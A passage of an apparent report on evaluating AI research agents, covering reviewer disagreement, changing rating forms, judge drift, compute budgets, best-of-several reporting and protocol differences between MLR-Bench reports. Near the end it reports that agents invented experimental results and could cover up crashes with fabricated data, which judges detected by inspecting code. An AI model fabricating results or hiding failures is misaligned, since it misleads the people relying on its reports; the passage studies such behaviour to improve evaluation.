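Across the 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three public reviews, Guo found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before any discussion. A committee's average score is steadier than one person's rating, so the two figures measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show that agreement collapsed.

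A rough calculation puts them on the same footing. If any two reviewers' ratings correlate at r, one reviewer's rating correlates with the mean of two others at

r × √(2 / (1 + r))

and the means of two groups of k reviewers correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that NeurIPS 2021 papers usually had four reviewers. The estimated correlation between two individual reviewers' scores for the same paper is about 0.25 for NeurIPS 2021 and 0.15 for ICLR 2027. For the average scores of two groups of reviewers to correlate at 0.8, each group would need about 12 reviewers per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 22 at ICLR 2027.

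The remaining difference does not prove that reviewers have become noisier, because the conferences are different and the ICLR 2027 form has only four ratings. Of the 125,031 initial reviews, 18.9% gave a 1, 57.5% a 2, 22.1% a 3 and 1.5% a 4. When more than half of all ratings are the same, many differences of opinion do not show up in the scores.

Huang also estimated that two ICLR committees would have disagreed 20% to 25% of the time in each year from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. In one analysis with two reviewers per committee, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. When Huang included withdrawn papers, the rise shrank to 0.21 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent growth in noise came from a change in which papers were withdrawn before the decision.

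The estimates come from a statistical model that Huang tested against NeurIPS 2021. For committees of four, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement on papers that received a decision, but the actual figure was 26.6%. Its estimates are better evidence of the trend than of the exact level of disagreement.

### ICLR's changing rating form

Huang recovered ICLR's earlier rating scales from the published scores, and Guo gives the 2027 scale.

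| Year | Possible ratings |
|---|---|
| 2017–2019 and 2021 | 1 to 10 |
| 2020 | 1, 3, 6, 8 |
| 2022–2025 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| 2027 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Official instructions are not always enough to reconstruct a rating scale. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide explains step by step how to write a review but does not list the possible ratings.

A new review form can change a paper's average score even when no reviewer's opinion has changed. Suppose one reviewer thinks a paper falls just short of acceptance and another thinks it just qualifies. On the 2022 form they could give it 5 and 6, an average of 5.5. On the 2020 form the nearest rating below 6 is 3, so the same opinions average 4.5. The form can also change how papers rank, because two papers with different scores on a ten-point scale may tie on a four-point one.

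Simple rescaling does not solve this. Multiplying the 2027 ratings by 2.5 would turn the most common rating, a 2, into a 5, but nobody knows whether those reviewers would have given a 5 on the old form.

Scores also depend on when the conference records them. ICLR's public ratings normally include reviewers' changes after the authors reply, and Huang cites a finding that disagreement between reviewers falls by about 9–10% at that stage. In the 2026 round, someone released the names of authors and reviewers during the discussion, and reports of threats and collusion followed. In response, ICLR (2026) reset every score to its value before the authors replied. A comparison of average ratings from 2025 and 2026 could therefore mix scores from two stages of review.

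### Who reviews, and under what conditions

Other features of a reviewer pool can also change scores. The table lists their expected effects, though researchers have measured only some of them.

| What changes | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Who the organizers recruit | Severity, and order if the new reviewers value different things |
| Expertise | Noise, and order if newcomers overlook errors or earlier work |
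| Workload | Noise from hurried reading |
| Rating form | Severity, order and noise |
| Acceptance rate | The bar for "accepted", and more noise in decisions when few papers pass |
| Knowledge that some papers are AI-written | Severity, and order if reviewers guess which papers |
| Use of language models | Severity and order, depending on the model; noise in either direction |

Reviewer recruitment now depends heavily on requiring authors to review. ICLR's 2027 author guidelines require anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. Each submission must also supply a reviewer for at least three papers, unless none of its authors has published at a recognized venue. One earlier publication is enough to qualify as a reviewer.

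In explaining the conference's new submission limits, the ICLR chairs warn that a fast-growing field may not have enough experts to review every submission, and that early-career researchers may miss common mistakes in experimental design. These are good reasons to expect the reviewer pool's standards to change, but they do not show by how much or in which direction.

The NeurIPS experiments are somewhat reassuring about noise, because disagreement did not visibly rise between 2014 and 2021. Annual submissions grew more than fivefold over that period, and the need for new reviewers grew with them. But the first experiment covered only 166 papers, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

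*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 that compared reviewers banned from using language models with reviewers allowed limited help from them. Scores, decisions and confidence were nearly identical under the two policies, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

This is reassuring about the choice of policy, but less so about reviewers' use of models. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it prohibited. Such rule-breaking makes the two groups more alike and could hide a real effect. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the conference also rejected 497 papers because their authors, serving as reviewers, had broken the rules they agreed to.

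If reviewers adopt a model's verdict, judge drift also affects the human scores. A reviewer pool that consulted Claude Opus 4.6 one year and the much stricter Opus 5.5 the next could seem to have raised its standards. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* offers one safeguard by requiring reviewers who use a model to submit their original, self-written assessment too. If reviewers comply, the chairs can compare the two versions.

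### The same researchers a few weeks later

Using the same reviewers each time would avoid differences caused by recruitment, but people do not always rate the same work the same way twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers did not know that any idea would be repeated. They rated each idea for overall quality from 0 to 10 and on eight narrower criteria, producing 7,938 ratings.

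The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second round. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study does not establish that standards drifted, despite its title. But it does show that individual ratings are unstable. Agreement between a researcher's two ratings of the same idea was 0.59, where 1 means identical ratings. A single researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before a reader could be confident that the researcher's opinion had changed.

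The hypothetical laboratory's agent saw its score fall by 0.4 points, from 5.6 to 5.2. That drop is smaller than the margin of error, which was almost 0.6 points even with 63 people rating an identical idea twice. Narrowing the margin to 0.2 points would take roughly 500 such pairs of ratings.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a system for choosing ideas had improved. They tuned it to the researchers' first-round ratings, then used it to select the ideas for the second round. The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first, which would have counted as progress in an ordinary evaluation. Subtracting each researcher's change in rating on the repeated idea changed the difference to −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

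That result doesn't settle whether the system improved a little or not at all, because a correction based on one repeated idea per person is noisy. But without the repeated idea, nobody would have known that a shift in standards could explain the gain.

The researchers' priorities seemed more stable than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each criterion counted towards overall quality. This suggests that, over a few weeks, changes in severity and noise are a bigger concern than changes in order. Priorities may change over several years as a field's interests shift.

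### A workshop paper that averaged 6.33

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known test of an AI agent under human review in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Their system, The AI Scientist, produced papers for an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which welcomed negative results. The team selected the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers without editing the text or the code. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and its reviewers knew that some were AI-written, but not which ones.

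One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, and the organizers said they would probably have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned to do with any AI-written paper that passed.

This was a real achievement for 2025, but it supports only a narrow conclusion about the agent's level. The 6.33 is the score of the best of three papers that people had picked from a larger set, so it does not estimate the agent's average quality. The success rate is also very uncertain, because one acceptance in three attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

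The venue matters just as much. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Yamada and colleagues report that the paper ranked in the top 45% of workshop submissions, or roughly 19th of 43. At the main conference's acceptance rate, the workshop would have taken only about 14 of them, and probably not this one. The main conference also attracts different papers and asks reviewers to apply a higher standard. The team's researchers judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

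Workshop scores also cannot be transferred directly to the main conference's scale. One of the workshop's reviewers gave the paper a 7, a rating the main conference's form did not include that year. A 6 means that a paper deserves acceptance at the venue reviewing it, so a 6 is a lower absolute standard at a workshop that accepts most submissions.

Repeating the test a year later would not have solved the problem. The workshop series' 2025 theme was the limitations of deep learning broadly, but in 2026, according to ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines*, it was where large language models need to improve. If a new agent had two papers accepted in 2026, the improvement could have come from the agent, the theme, the reviewers or the competing papers.

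Even one conference's acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all valid submissions but 39% of those that reached a decision. Anyone comparing an agent's acceptance rate with the human rate has to state how they treat withdrawn papers, particularly if the agent never withdraws any.

### Can people still check the judges?

A defender of human review can accept all this and still argue that judges need an outside check. If a judge gives high scores to papers that experts consider worthless, the experts have better grounds for their view because they can rerun the experiments and build on the results. Guo likewise concludes that anyone who sets a pass mark on a judge's scores must validate it against human decisions for each new version of the judge. The ICLR chairs go further and argue that people should decide which results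 matter because research ultimately serves human understanding.

This is a persuasive reason to keep people involved, but a single human reviewer is a poor check. Guo compared Claude Opus 5.5 and a single reviewer with the average of two other reviewers on 99 ICLR 2027 papers. Opus 5.5's correlation with that average was 0.44, and the single reviewer's was 0.23. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, so Opus 5.5 may not be better, but the result doesn't support treating one person's rating as the truth. Guo also notes that AI may have helped with some of the human reviews.

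King and Worthington (2026) challenge the reply more directly. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, they found that AI-written reviews of journal articles beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But a better review does not guarantee a stable score, since Opus 5.5's more thorough critiques were one reason its accept share fell.

Human review can therefore check a judge at one date, if enough people read each paper, but it cannot by itself make scores from different dates comparable. A judge that matches the reviewers of 2025 may be stricter or more lenient than a successor that matches the reviewers of 2027, because the reviewers themselves may differ.

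Having some of the same people review in both years would help an evaluator correct for a pool that has gained harsher members, because their scores on papers they share with other reviewers show how harsh each person is. This overlap does not correct for changes in the returning reviewers' own standards. To detect those changes, the returning reviewers would have to score some of the old papers again, which is the idea behind anchor outputs.

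The other is to mix the agent's papers with human papers and hide which are which. Suppose the agent's papers average 4.8 and the human papers 5.5. If the next year's reviewers score everything half a point lower, the averages become 4.3 and 5.0, but the gap remains 0.7. Shared severity cancels in the same way when one judge scores two systems. It doesn't cancel if reviewers recognize AI-written prose and score it lower or higher for that reason.

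Blind mixing also uses human papers as the standard, and they are changing too. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) announced in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that authors could get free feedback from a Gemini-based tool before the ICLR 2027 deadline. When ICML offered the tool, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said its feedback had led them to run new experiments. If such help improves human papers, an agent's research could improve over a year and still fall further behind them.

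## How much does the compute budget change a score?

The laboratory in the invented example also changed its compute budget between 2025 and 2026. To separate the effect of that change from that of a better model, an evaluator needs to know how the agent's scores change with extra resources. Several teams have measured this, mostly on tasks that a script can score, because a script can easily check the agent's work many times during a run. There is less evidence for papers scored by judges.

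### The parts of a budget

Wall-clock time is the hours from start to finish. Tokens are the pieces of text the model reads and writes, and they cost money. Accelerators are the chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that run the agent's experiments. The evaluator may also let several agents work in parallel, allow several attempts, or score only the best output.

Most evaluators fix one or two of these and leave the rest free.

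| What the evaluator fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Tokens, if the provider serves the model faster or more agents work in parallel |
| Tokens | Money, if prices change; experiments completed, if the GPUs are faster |
| Money | Tokens, if prices fall |
| GPU hours | Experiments completed, if the chips are newer; tokens spent on planning |
| Number of attempts | The length and cost of each attempt |

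*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven models on the same 36 optimization tasks, with the same scaffold and the same time limit for each task (2 to 12 hours). The average cost of an attempt still ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The difference in cost per attempt is large enough to affect which model scores highest. Opus 4.7 had the best average score, 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663, but 0.772 when only the best of its three attempts at each task counted. At $16.50 each, those three attempts together cost a little over half as much as one Opus 4.7 attempt. This approach works only if there is a way to identify the best attempt. These tasks come with a script for that, which open-ended research tasks lack.

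Even a budget in dollars depends on how a team prices tokens. Li and colleagues priced all input tokens at the full rate, although providers often discount text the model has recently read. A team that counted the discount would report a smaller budget for the same work.

Prices also change over time. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent $10 per run, which bought about 40 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens. If prices halved a year later, the same $10 would buy twice as many tokens, while the two reports could list identical budgets.

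### Budgets on different benchmarks

Garikaparthi and colleagues also compiled the budgets of other benchmarks. Their list includes MLR-Bench, MLRC-Bench and their own ResearchGym, as well as MLGym (a set of machine learning tasks), RE-Bench (which compares agents with human experts on research engineering) and PaperBench (in which agents reproduce published papers).

| Benchmark | GPU memory | Time | Approximate cost |
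|---|---|---|---|
| MLGym | 640 GB | 30 minutes | $1 |
| MLR-Bench | 96 GB | Not listed | $2 |
| MLRC-Bench | 48 GB or more | 5 hours | $2 |
| ResearchGym | 12 GB | 12–24 hours | $10–20 |
| RE-Bench | 640 GB | 8–32 hours | $123 |
| PaperBench | 24 GB | 12 hours | $466 |

Of the benchmarks in the table, MLGym needs the most GPU memory but the least money and time. Even PaperBench's cost is small compared with the $3,000 in model fees that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each paper.

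Using the same time limit everywhere would not make the benchmarks equivalent, because agents progress at different rates on different tasks. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu et al., 2025) has 20 tasks on language model research, many of which require long training runs. Agents took more than 11 hours to reach their best results there, compared with about 1.75 hours on PaperBench. A five-hour limit would therefore give agents more than twice the time they need to peak on PaperBench, but less than half the time they need on InnovatorBench.

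### More search, better papers

In the best-known experiment on judged papers, Yamada and colleagues varied how many experiments The AI Scientist could run. The system organizes its experiments as a tree. Each node is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots, and can run for up to an hour. The work has four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main research, and ablations, which remove or vary parts of the method to see which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next.

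The team used Claude Sonnet 4 and set budgets of 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes, split evenly between the last two stages. To isolate the effect of the search, they saved a run's main-research stage and reused parts of it. For the four-node budget, for example, they took only the first two nodes of that stage, chose the better one, and ran two ablation nodes from it. They produced six papers at each budget, two for each of three ideas. Their judge, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, reviewed every paper five times.

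Papers scored higher when the system had more nodes, and Yamada and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and quality as strong. This is fairly good evidence that more compute caused the higher scores, because the model, the ideas, and the judge stayed the same, so the judge's severity cancels out in the comparison.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. The error bars treat the 30 reviews at each budget as independent samples, but those reviews cover only six papers and three ideas. Five reviews of one paper mostly repeat the same information, so the true uncertainty is larger than the error bars show.

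The node count also leaves out the first two stages. If these used their full allocation of 32 to 40 nodes, as in the team's main comparison of models, the eightfold increase in counted nodes less than doubled the total number of experiments. Readers therefore can't use the node count to tell what doubling the whole budget would do.

### When extra budget does nothing

In other experiments, more resources brought little or no improvement. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that their GPT-5 agent's performance levelled off after about nine hours. When they resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve. The agent spent most of the extra time on retries, debugging and near-copies of earlier experiments.

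In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MLR-Bench, found the same on PaperBench. They ran two standard scaffolds with the model GLM-5, both with one GPU and 24 hours per task. The simpler scaffold cost $4.90 per task and scored 22.58 out of 100. The other, which pushes the agent to keep working, cost $54.90, about eleven times as much, and scored 22.37.

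The team's own system, AiScientist (unrelated to The AI Scientist), scored 33.73 for $12.20. It stores plans, logs and diagnoses in files that later steps can read, which may be why it makes better use of long runs. How much a given budget improves the score therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

### When the ranking depends on the budget

RE-Bench was an early demonstration that the time limit can determine whether agents or human experts score higher. Wijk, Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Those models are long out of date, so the result doesn't show who would score higher now.

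Agents can also overtake each other as a run goes on. Chen and colleagues tracked scores over the full 24 hours on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine learning competitions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, was especially strong in the first few hours and then largely levelled off. AiScientist started slowly, probably because it spent its early hours on planning and setup, but kept improving and finished ahead.

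An invented example shows how much this can matter. Agent A scores 4.0 with a budget of $10 and gains 0.2 points each time the budget doubles. Agent B scores 3.6 at $10 and gains 0.5 per doubling. With a budget of x dollars, their scores are

A: 4.0 + 0.2 × log₂(x/10)

B: 3.6 + 0.5 × log₂(x/10)

| Budget | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4.0 | 3.6 | A by 0.4 |
| $20 | 4.2 | 4.1 | A by 0.1 |
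| $40 | 4.4 | 4.6 | B by 0.2 |
| $80 | 4.6 | 5.1 | B by 0.5 |

At a budget of $10, agent B scores 0.4 points below agent A, but it gains 0.3 points on A each time the budget doubles, so the two tie at about $25. Two laboratories testing these agents would rank A first at $10 and B first at $80, and each ranking would be correct for its budget.

Now suppose that one report gives A's score at $10 and another gives B's at $80. B appears to lead by 1.1 points, which is more than twice its lead when both agents have $80, and at $10 B would be behind. No single budget correction can fix the comparison, because raising the budget from $10 to $80 adds 0.6 points to A's score and 1.5 to B's. A judge's severity can also change different agents' scores by different amounts.

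A smaller compute budget could also explain why the laboratory's score fell from 5.6 to 5.2. If its 2026 agent gains 0.5 points per doubling of compute and had half the 2025 budget, the cut alone would lower the score by 0.5 points, more than the 0.4-point fall.

The straight-line gains in this example cannot continue forever, as ResearchGym's nine-hour plateau shows. A's and B's formulas are therefore unreliable for predicting their scores at $10,000.

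### Reporting the best of several attempts

An evaluator who runs an agent ten times can publish the average or the best result. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best result is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean with three runs, 1.54 with ten, and 2.51 with a hundred.

If an agent's papers vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, reporting the best of ten adds an average of 0.77 points, almost twice the fall in the invented laboratory's score. Some of this gain comes from scoring error. Suppose the papers' real quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the judge's errors have one of 0.3, which combine to give 0.5. If the judge's scores decide which paper is best, the winner is on average only 0.49 points better than a typical paper. The other 0.28 points come from the judge overrating the chosen paper.

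Scoring the winner again with the same judge would remove that 0.28 only if the judge's errors were new each time. A judge tends to repeat its mistakes, as Yang and colleagues found when they asked the same model several times, so a different judge or a reviewer gives a better check.

Picking the best of several runs can raise a score even more than the normal distribution suggests, because agents sometimes fail completely. ResearchGym's GPT-5 agent averaged 0.39 of the human researchers' performance over three runs per task, but 0.76 counting only the best run on each task. On one task, only one of the three runs produced a valid result, so the best score was three times the average.

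Scoring a model's best attempt instead of its final or average one can also reorder the models or narrow the gaps between them. In tests by Wu and colleagues that allowed several submissions, GPT-5 beat GLM-4.5 by 12.04 to 11.85 on the final submission but lost by 12.52 to 13.35 on the best one. Li and colleagues found a gap of 0.237 between the strongest and weakest models when they averaged three attempts, and 0.122 when they took the best. On tasks that involve writing fast GPU code, Opus 4.7 led on the average and GPT-5.5 led on the best attempt.

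Taking the best of several attempts is legitimate. Human researchers also abandon most of their ideas, and a laboratory that wants one good result may care more about an agent's best work than its typical work. How to interpret the score depends on who chooses the best attempt and whether the budget includes the rejected ones. Choosing is part of the agent's ability if the agent does it, but if people choose, some of the credit belongs to them. For example, people picked one of The AI Scientist's workshop submissions from 24 write-ups.

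A $100 budget can fund one long attempt or ten $10 attempts, and which scores higher depends on the agent. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, the best of ten $10 papers by agent A would score about 4.77, slightly above the 4.66 expected from a single $100 attempt. For agent B, the best of ten would score about 4.37, well below the 5.26 expected from a single $100 attempt. Two evaluators who both spent $100 per agent could therefore disagree about which agent is better if they split the budget differently.

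### Matched baselines and borrowed scores

Few teams can rerun every rival system, so papers often copy scores from a public leaderboard. Chen and colleagues handled this well by separating three kinds of comparison. Their matched baselines used the same model as AiScientist, with one GPU and 24 hours. They also ran Codex under their own setup but with a different model, and labeled that result a reference. They quoted other teams' leaderboard scores only for context.

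ML-Master 2.0, a rival scaffold to AiScientist, won a medal in 75.76% of competitions on the MLE-Bench Lite leaderboard, where it used a DeepSeek model, but in only 65.15% in the matched test with GLM-5. AiScientist scored 81.82%, which is about 6 points above the leaderboard score and nearly 17 above the matched one. The 17-point lead is better evidence about the scaffold because both scaffolds used the same model.

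Systems given the same GPU and hours still differed in spending. On PaperBench, AiScientist cost more than twice as much as the simpler baseline with either model, but much less than the other baseline. Higher spending is unlikely to explain AiScientist's lead, because the costlier baseline did no better than the simpler one with GLM-5 and only slightly better with Gemini 3 Flash. Readers can check this only because Chen and colleagues published the cost per task beside each score.

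### Should every agent get the same budget?

The simplest remedy is to give every agent the same compute budget. This prevents a laboratory from using more compute than its rivals and attributing the higher score to a better model. It also requires only one run per agent and task, plus repeats to account for noise.

One objection to equal budgets is that they understate the abilities of models built to use more compute. Training a model to plan for hours, or to coordinate many copies of itself, helps little under a $10 limit. AiScientist would have looked mediocre if Chen and colleagues had stopped every run after three hours. On this view, a fair test gives each agent the resources its developers recommend.

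The objection is right that a score at $10 is poor evidence of what an agent could do with $1,000, and anyone worried about the most capable use of a model needs the score at $1,000. But letting developers choose their own budgets makes the comparison worse, because the scores would then partly measure how much each developer was willing to spend. Giving every model the same large budget would show whether one makes better use of it. For example, Agent B's advantage over Agent A is visible when both have $80.

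Giving models equal budgets also requires choosing a unit. Equal money favours cheap models, and equal time favours fast ones. In comparisons across years, equal money measures what a customer can buy, including the effect of falling prices, while equal tokens and hardware come closer to measuring the model itself. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can give quite different rates of progress.

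A curve of score against compute budget compares agents at more than one limit. It shows where one agent overtakes another and where extra spending stops helping, and two reports with different maximum budgets can still be compared at the budgets both curves cover. But curves are expensive to produce for judged papers. A script can score a single run every hour, while a judge needs a finished paper at each budget, and enough papers to average out the noise. Yamada and colleagues saved money by reusing the early part of each run, which made their samples less independent.

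### Measuring the compute needed to reach a result

The third remedy is to measure how much compute each agent needs to reach a given score. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* to measure how well models design experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, on topics such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and used a script to score the results.

The model under test, called the Researcher, plans the experiments and interprets the results but writes none of the experimental code. A separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 carries out the experiments for every Researcher, so differences in coding skill do not affect the comparison. Each run may use one Nvidia H100 GPU for up to 40 hours and may last up to 120 hours in total.

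Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the Researcher's job under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. To compare a model with this baseline, the team uses the lower of their two final scores as the target. It counts the whole budget for the side with the lower score, but only the GPU hours used before first reaching the target for the other side. If the expert finished at the target after 40 GPU hours and the model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

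Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably more efficient than the best expert, but its advantage could be small or as large as fourfold. A run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. If anything, the comparison favored the humans, because the baseline is the best of about three experts per task, while a model's figure is the average of six runs.

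The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in final scores when they ignored the compute used. Relative to the experts, those scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period.

These results are consistent because, when returns diminish, reaching an old score much faster may raise the final score only slightly. Doubling agent A's efficiency, for example, raises its score by only 0.2 points. Someone reporting on the same runs could therefore conclude that progress has sped up dramatically or not at all, so they need to specify whether they mean the speed of reaching an old score or the final score.

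Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier does not count the tokens that the Researcher generates, so a newer model that thinks for longer between experiments can look more efficient because its extra thinking is left out. That is reasonable if GPU time for experiments is the scarce resource, but it means the trend does not measure total cost. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that a different set of tasks, budget, coding agent or group of experts could change both the multipliers and the doubling time. Because each run uses one GPU for one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same hardware, not that a laboratory could manage with half as many GPUs.

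Both sides must also be able to reach the fixed result. Every model whose run ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier on that task, so comparing with experts cannot distinguish early models from each other. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared older models with GPT-4 and newer ones with Opus 5.0 or the experts, then multiplied the ratios between these references to put everything on one scale. The long-term trend depends on those ratios as well as on the models' own runs.

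For open-ended papers, the target would have to be a judge's score, such as 5.0 out of 10, and small errors in scoring would become large errors in compute. If an agent gains g points per doubling and the judge's severity shifts by d points, the compute that the agent seems to need changes by a factor of

2^(d/g)

If a stricter judge scored the same work 0.4 points lower, agent A would appear to need four times as much compute to reach a given score, and agent B about 1.7 times as much, even though neither agent had changed. Agents can therefore be compared by the compute they need to reach a fixed result, instead of by their scores, only if the same judge version decides when each has reached it.

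## Which changes of protocol break comparison between reports?

Two reports can differ in several parts of the protocol, the P term of a score, and still publish results under the same benchmark name.

This has happened to MLR-Bench, where Chen and colleagues reported a score of 4.70 out of 10 in 2025 for their scaffold MLR-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, October 2026) reported 3.10 for MLR-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model from the same company. Both teams used the same ten tasks and scoring criteria. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the newer model is 1.6 points worse at research.

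### Three reports on one benchmark

YouRA is a scaffold that keeps its hypotheses, failures and evidence in files, so that later steps can check a paper's claims against them. A third report, *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, is by Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the team that wrote *Into the Unknown*). They trained a model on records of its own best work, repeated the cycle, and used MLR-Bench to test whether the model had improved.

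| | Chen and colleagues | Woo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10, from ICLR 2025 workshops | The same 10 | 12 others, from 2023–2025 |
| Scaffolds | MLR-Agent, AI Scientist-v2 | MLR-Agent, AI Scientist-v2, YouRA | qwen-code |
| Judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Judge sees | Paper and code | Paper, code, results and logs, cut if too long | Paper and code |
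| Hardware | Four RTX 3090 GPUs | Up to five H100 GPUs | No GPU, two-hour limit |
| Overall scores | 3.75 to 4.70 | 3.10 to 5.05 | 1.58 to 2.40 |

The drop from 4.70 to 3.10 has several possible causes. None of the 2025 judges took part in 2026, and this change alone could explain most of the drop, since the Gemini judge of 2025 had given the older system only 3.50. The model that runs the experiments also changed, because Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every MLR-Agent run, while Woo and colleagues matched it to the model under test.

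### Tasks and subsets

An "MLR-Bench score" can refer to different tasks. Chen and colleagues reported that o4-mini scored 8.17 for research proposals, 5.90 for papers written from supplied experimental results, and 3.95 for the whole process from task to paper.

Average scores also depend on which tasks are chosen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall marks on the ten tasks had a standard deviation of 1.22. If other tasks vary as much, the difference between the averages of two random sets of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, even with the same agent and judge. Hand-picked sets can differ more. The original ten tasks mostly concern trustworthy AI, while Lee and colleagues' twelve include differential equations, materials science and financial AI.

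A reader can catch a change in the subset of tasks by comparing the stated number of tasks with the number of runs. Lee and colleagues' main text lists 107 MLR-Bench tasks, but their results come from 60 runs per model (twelve tasks run five times each).

The unit of scoring can change even when the tasks do not. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems divided into smaller steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the steps but only 4.6% of the complete problems. When the evaluators supplied scientific background, it solved 12.3% of the complete problems.

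### Scaffold, tools and web access

Woo and colleagues ran three models in two older scaffolds, with the same tasks and judges throughout.

| Model | MLR-Agent | AI Scientist-v2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 3.62 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.62 | 4.28 | +0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.42 | 3.88 | −0.54 |

Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.80 points higher than Opus 4.5 with the MLR-Agent scaffold but 0.40 points lower with AI Scientist-v2. With only ten tasks, this reversal could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a ranking of models will hold under a different scaffold.

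Access to tools can affect scores even more. When Woo and colleagues removed YouRA's external tools, which include web search, literature search, code navigation and memory, its score fell by 1.38 points with Sonnet 4.5, 1.40 with Opus 4.5 and 0.63 with Sonnet 4.6. Because they removed all the tools at once, the test does not show how much web access contributes.

The value of web access also changes over time. MLR-Bench's tasks come from past workshops whose accepted papers are now online, so a later agent can look up how human researchers responded to the same call for papers. MLR-Agent's literature-review prompt specifies papers published between 2023 and 2025, so running it unchanged in late 2026 steers the agent away from the newest work, and a judge with access to that work may lower the novelty mark. Updating the years changes the scaffold. Evaluators can often tell which has happened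 from the dates of the papers in the agent's search logs and reference lists.

*AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) requires every proposal in the same structured format and shows the agent and the judge the same limits on computing and labour, so a scaffold can affect the score only through the proposal's content. Woo and colleagues had no shared format when they compared proposals from YouRA and MLR-Agent. They had Claude Opus 4.5 convert YouRA's proposals into the benchmark's layout, so the resulting scores also depend on that conversion.

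### What the judge sees

A judge that reads only the paper cannot check most of its results. Chen and colleagues' judges could inspect the code, and they found more invented results than the human reviewers, who mostly read the papers. This may explain why the judges scored soundness 0.69 points lower than the reviewers. If so, the gap comes from the difference in materials, and it would be a mistake to correct the scores for judge severity.

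Agents that often invent data should gain the most when judges can't see the code. Woo and colleagues had two AI analysers inspect the files behind 30 papers from each scaffold. Both agreed that the experiments used real data in 27 of YouRA's papers, 17 of AI Scientist-v2's and 11 of MLR-Agent's. Hiding the code would therefore probably help MLR-Agent most and narrow YouRA's lead.

Truncation changes the materials a judge sees, but less visibly. When a run produced more text than a judge could take in, Woo and colleagues kept the full paper and cut the combined code, results and logs from the end until the request fitted. They warn that this may hurt papers with long code or logs, because the judge may not see the evidence for a genuine result. It could also help an agent if the missing part records a crash that the agent covered up with an invented result. Because judges differ in how much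 they can read, members of one panel may have marked the same paper on different evidence.

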